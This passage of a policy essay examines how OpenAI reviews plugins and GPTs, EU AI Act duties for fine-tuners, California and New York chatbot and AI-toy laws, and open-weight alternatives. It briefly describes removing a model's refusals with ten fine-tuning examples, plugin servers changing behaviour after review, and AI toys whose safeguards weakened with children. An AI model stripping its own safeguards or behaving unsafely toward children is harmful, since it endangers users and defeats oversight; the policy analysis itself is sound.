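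Suspending an account stops whatever the developer was doing through it, but only after somebody has noticed. Suspension also harms a wrongly accused developer more than any other control does, because it takes the whole product offline, not just the disputed part. OpenAI reserves the right to remove a plugin "at any time and for any reason without notice", and it accepts appeals. Its responses to two studies of the GPT Store suggest that it acts on some reports much more thoroughly than on others.

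### What a reviewer can inspect

The move from custom GPTs to plugins gives OpenAI's reviewers more to examine.

| | Custom GPT in the store | Plugin in the public directory |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | OpenAI hosts them and can read them | OpenAI receives them as files and scans them before review |
| Outside services | A description of each action and a link to a privacy policy | Tool descriptions taken from the live server, and a test account if the service requires a login |
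| Examples of use | Optional starter questions | With a server: five requests that should work, three that should not, and a video |
| Developer | A name from billing details, or a web domain | A verified person or business, with proof of control over the server's domain |
| Code of the outside service | Hidden | Hidden |

The test account is the most useful addition, because a reviewer can watch the plugin work instead of trusting a description. OpenAI also lists undisclosed personal data among its common reasons for rejection. If a plugin returns a type of user data that its privacy policy doesn't mention, the developer has to remove the data or amend the policy. This check was badly needed, because Carrillo and colleagues had found such omissions in most of the relevant policies for custom GPTs.

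The examples of use are weaker evidence, because the developer writes them. OpenAI's illustration is a plugin for searching notes, which should decline requests to transfer $100, delete all the notes or open somebody else's workspace. These are sensible checks for an honest product, but a developer with something to hide could submit three requests that the plugin was certain to decline.

A plugin that contains only instructions needs no examples. Such plugins are the closest equivalent of most custom GPTs, since only about 2.4% of GPTs had an action. When a developer converts a typical GPT to a plugin, the reviewer gets text, files and the results of an automatic scan, which is not much more than OpenAI already had.

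Reviewers also can't see what an outside service will do later. OpenAI stores the description of each tool, not a copy of the server's program, and changes on the server take effect before any scan can find them. Suppose a plugin has a tool called "find recipe" that takes an ingredient and returns text. If the server starts returning casino advertisements, the tool's name, inputs and description stay the same, so the daily scan has no change to detect. OpenAI would then most likely find out from user reports.

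### The European Union's division of duties

OpenAI decides how much of this checking to do, but the law increasingly determines who is responsible for the result. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. When one company supplies a model and another builds it into a product for the EU market, the supplier keeps the duties for the model and the second company takes on those for the finished system, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. OpenAI therefore has to document its model, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, while a shop that uses the model in a sales assistant has none of those duties.

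Fine-tuning complicates this because the developer changes the model itself. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the guidelines make a developer who modifies a model a model provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The European Commission assumes such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Its *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances.

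A hypothetical case shows how exceptional. Suppose that a developer fine-tunes a model of 100 billion parameters (its weights) on 10 million tokens, which is about 7.5 million words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out the correction. The total is

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The developer's run would have to be more than 550,000 times larger to reach it. With the same model, that would take about 5.6 trillion tokens, which is more text than any toy company or school is ever likely to have.

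Developers often don't know how much computing was used to train the original model, because providers don't always publish it. If they can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to Freshfields. Even the lower figure is more than 5,000 times the computing used in the example. The few developers who do cross the threshold have to document only their modification, unless the original is a model with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. In that case, they take on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

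Under the rule, a bakery that trains a chatbot on its recipes does not have to document a language model. However, the amount of computing is a poor test of danger. Qi and colleagues needed only ten training examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests. Someone who removed a model's refusals that way would almost certainly not become its provider under the guidelines.

The small developer still has duties as the maker of a system, and how strict they are depends on what the chatbot is for. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who puts a chatbot on the EU market under their own name has had to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. The Act's bans, which include systems that exploit a child's vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm, have applied since February 2025. The strictest duties, such as risk management and human oversight,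 fall on "high-risk" systems, for example those that mark exams or sort job applications. An algebra tutor that only explains would normally not be high-risk, but it could be if a school used it to grade pupils. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, which can include toys. They also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026.

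### Companion chatbots and toys in the United States

California regulates the finished chatbot and holds whoever offers it responsible. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Customer-service bots are exempt. The operator is any person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that a company can therefore be liable for a chatbot it didn't develop. Under this definition, both OpenAI and the developer of a virtual girlfriend in the GPT Store might count as operators, but a court would have to decide.

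An operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. It may not let anyone talk to the chatbot unless it has a published protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. For users the operator knows are minors, the 2025 law added requirements to remind them every three hours to take a break and to take reasonable measures against sexual material.

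California has since replaced these rules for minors. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

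Operators must now determine users' ages or give every user the protections meant for children, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, so the new law no longer depends on whether an operator knows a user's age. Before launching a chatbot that children may use, operators must assess its risks in writing. By default, the chatbot may not keep a lasting memory of a child, with some exceptions from age 16, and must limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. It may not express romantic interest in a child or encourage one to rely on it for emotional support. Independent auditors will check compliance, and according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury.

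The memory rule matches the weakness PIRG found in the toy panda, which carried unsafe conversations over to later sessions. The one-hour limit fits the evidence less well, because the safeguards of two toys in the same tests began to weaken well before an hour had passed.

For toys themselves, California and New York have chosen temporary bans. The table compares the four laws.

| Law | What it covers | When it applies | What a violation can cost |
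|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Most duties since 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 | Actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater |
| California, SB 1119 | Companion chatbots and children | In effect from 1 January 2027; most duties from 1 July 2027 | Up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
| California, SB 867 | Toys for under-16s that include a companion chatbot | Until 1 January 2031 | As under SB 243 |
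| New York | Toys for children of 12 and under with a built-in AI companion | Five years from 22 February 2027 | Up to $15,000 a day |

California's ban forbids making AI chatbot toys, selling them or offering them to retailers, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). New York's ban starts too late for the 2026 holiday season, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years*. Its sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, wants experts to use the pause to study how the toys affect children, and an interagency task force is to do that work, according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*.

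Both bans depend on the idea of a relationship. New York's definition includes remembering earlier conversations, personalising replies and asking about feelings. A manufacturer could argue that a toy is not a companion if it treats every question as a new conversation, as Miko 3 largely did in PIRG's 2025 tests, even though such a toy can still tell a child where to find matches.

US Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked six toy companies, including Mattel and FoloToy, what safeguards they use. More than 100 organisations and individuals then urged the companies to publish their answers, according to Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026).

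### Who should do the checking

R.J. Cross of PIRG wants providers to vet developers before they put a model into a toy. Her main reason is that toy companies could have spotted many of the problems in PIRG's tests if they had looked harder. She also says the public has "practically no idea" how these companies test their products. Rachel Franz, who directs a programme for young children at the campaign group Fairplay, adds that the toys often run on the same systems that have already harmed older children. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote both SB 243 and the Californian toy ban, doesn't want to wait for providers or toy companies to act. His office argues in the California State Senate's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* that the toys lack proper safeguards for the children they are sold to.

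Opponents mostly object to particular rules. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), a comment by a free-market think tank, argues that the ban is overly broad and would keep useful technology from children and discourage investment. The Toy Association, which represents manufacturers, prefers safety studies to moratoriums. The Los Angeles Times reports that the trade group TechNet wants lawmakers to enforce existing laws before they pass new ones. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of AB 2023, a related children's bill, the American Innovators Network complained that the bill's costs would fall disproportionately on start-ups. The Children's Advocacy Institute told the same committee that the bill did too little.

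None of these groups sets out a full scheme of open access with liability for developers. The closest is OpenAI's own terms, under which almost anyone can build a chatbot and the developer is solely responsible for it. A good argument for this arrangement is that the developer knows what the product is for and can test it in use, while OpenAI may see only ordinary requests. Open access also lets a teacher with no budget build a tutoring chatbot in an afternoon.

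But liability works only if somebody notices the harm and can find a developer with enough money to pay. A parent who never hears what a toy says to their child will not sue. A foreign manufacturer may be beyond the reach of the courts, and a student who published a GPT for fun may be unable to pay damages. A check beforehand is most useful in these cases.

Vetting every developer would be expensive and isn't necessary. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a provider gains a million new developers a year and spends half an hour vetting each. That would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 280 people. If the provider asked at sign-up who makes products for children, and 2% said they did, vetting only those would take about six people. Some developers would lie, but a lie would at least give the provider a simple reason to close the account, and it would make the developer's position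 in court much worse.

### What happens when a developer can go elsewhere

OpenAI's controls apply only within its own service. A suspended developer can sign up with another provider, and several ask no more questions at sign-up than OpenAI does. The developer can also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider. Nobody can then suspend access to the model, and anyone with the skill to fine-tune it can weaken its refusals. Small developers will usually rent computers to run the model, so a hosting company may still be able to cut them off, but they can also change hosts.

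How much a developer loses by switching depends on how good the open models are. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. On its index of general ability, the gap averaged 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag in some fields, at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills as of October 2026, and about seven months in a test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs.

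The true gap may be wider. The LessWrong essay *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That adjustment would raise Epoch's average from four months to nearly eight. The essay also mentions that tests may overstate the gap, because researchers often run open models through outside hosts, some of which may run them badly.

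For most of the products that researchers found breaking OpenAI's rules, a lag of four or even eight months makes no difference. Kumma was running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, when it failed PIRG's tests, and open models have long since passed that level. A virtual girlfriend or an essay-writing service doesn't need the newest model either. The lag matters for the most dangerous uses, where the newest abilities count. If safeguards stop a group from using OpenAI's best model to break into computers, defenders may gain about half a year before an open model can do the same.

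Suspension is still useful even though developers can switch to an open-weight model, because switching takes effort and many offenders seem to have little at stake. Shen and colleagues saw only a handful of developers use the same account to replace a GPT that had been removed. A developer who switches also loses ChatGPT's audience.

It is harder for a manufacturer to avoid rules about the finished product by switching models. California's ban will cover a talking bear whether it runs on GPT-5.1, on Mistral Large or on a model that the manufacturer hosts itself.
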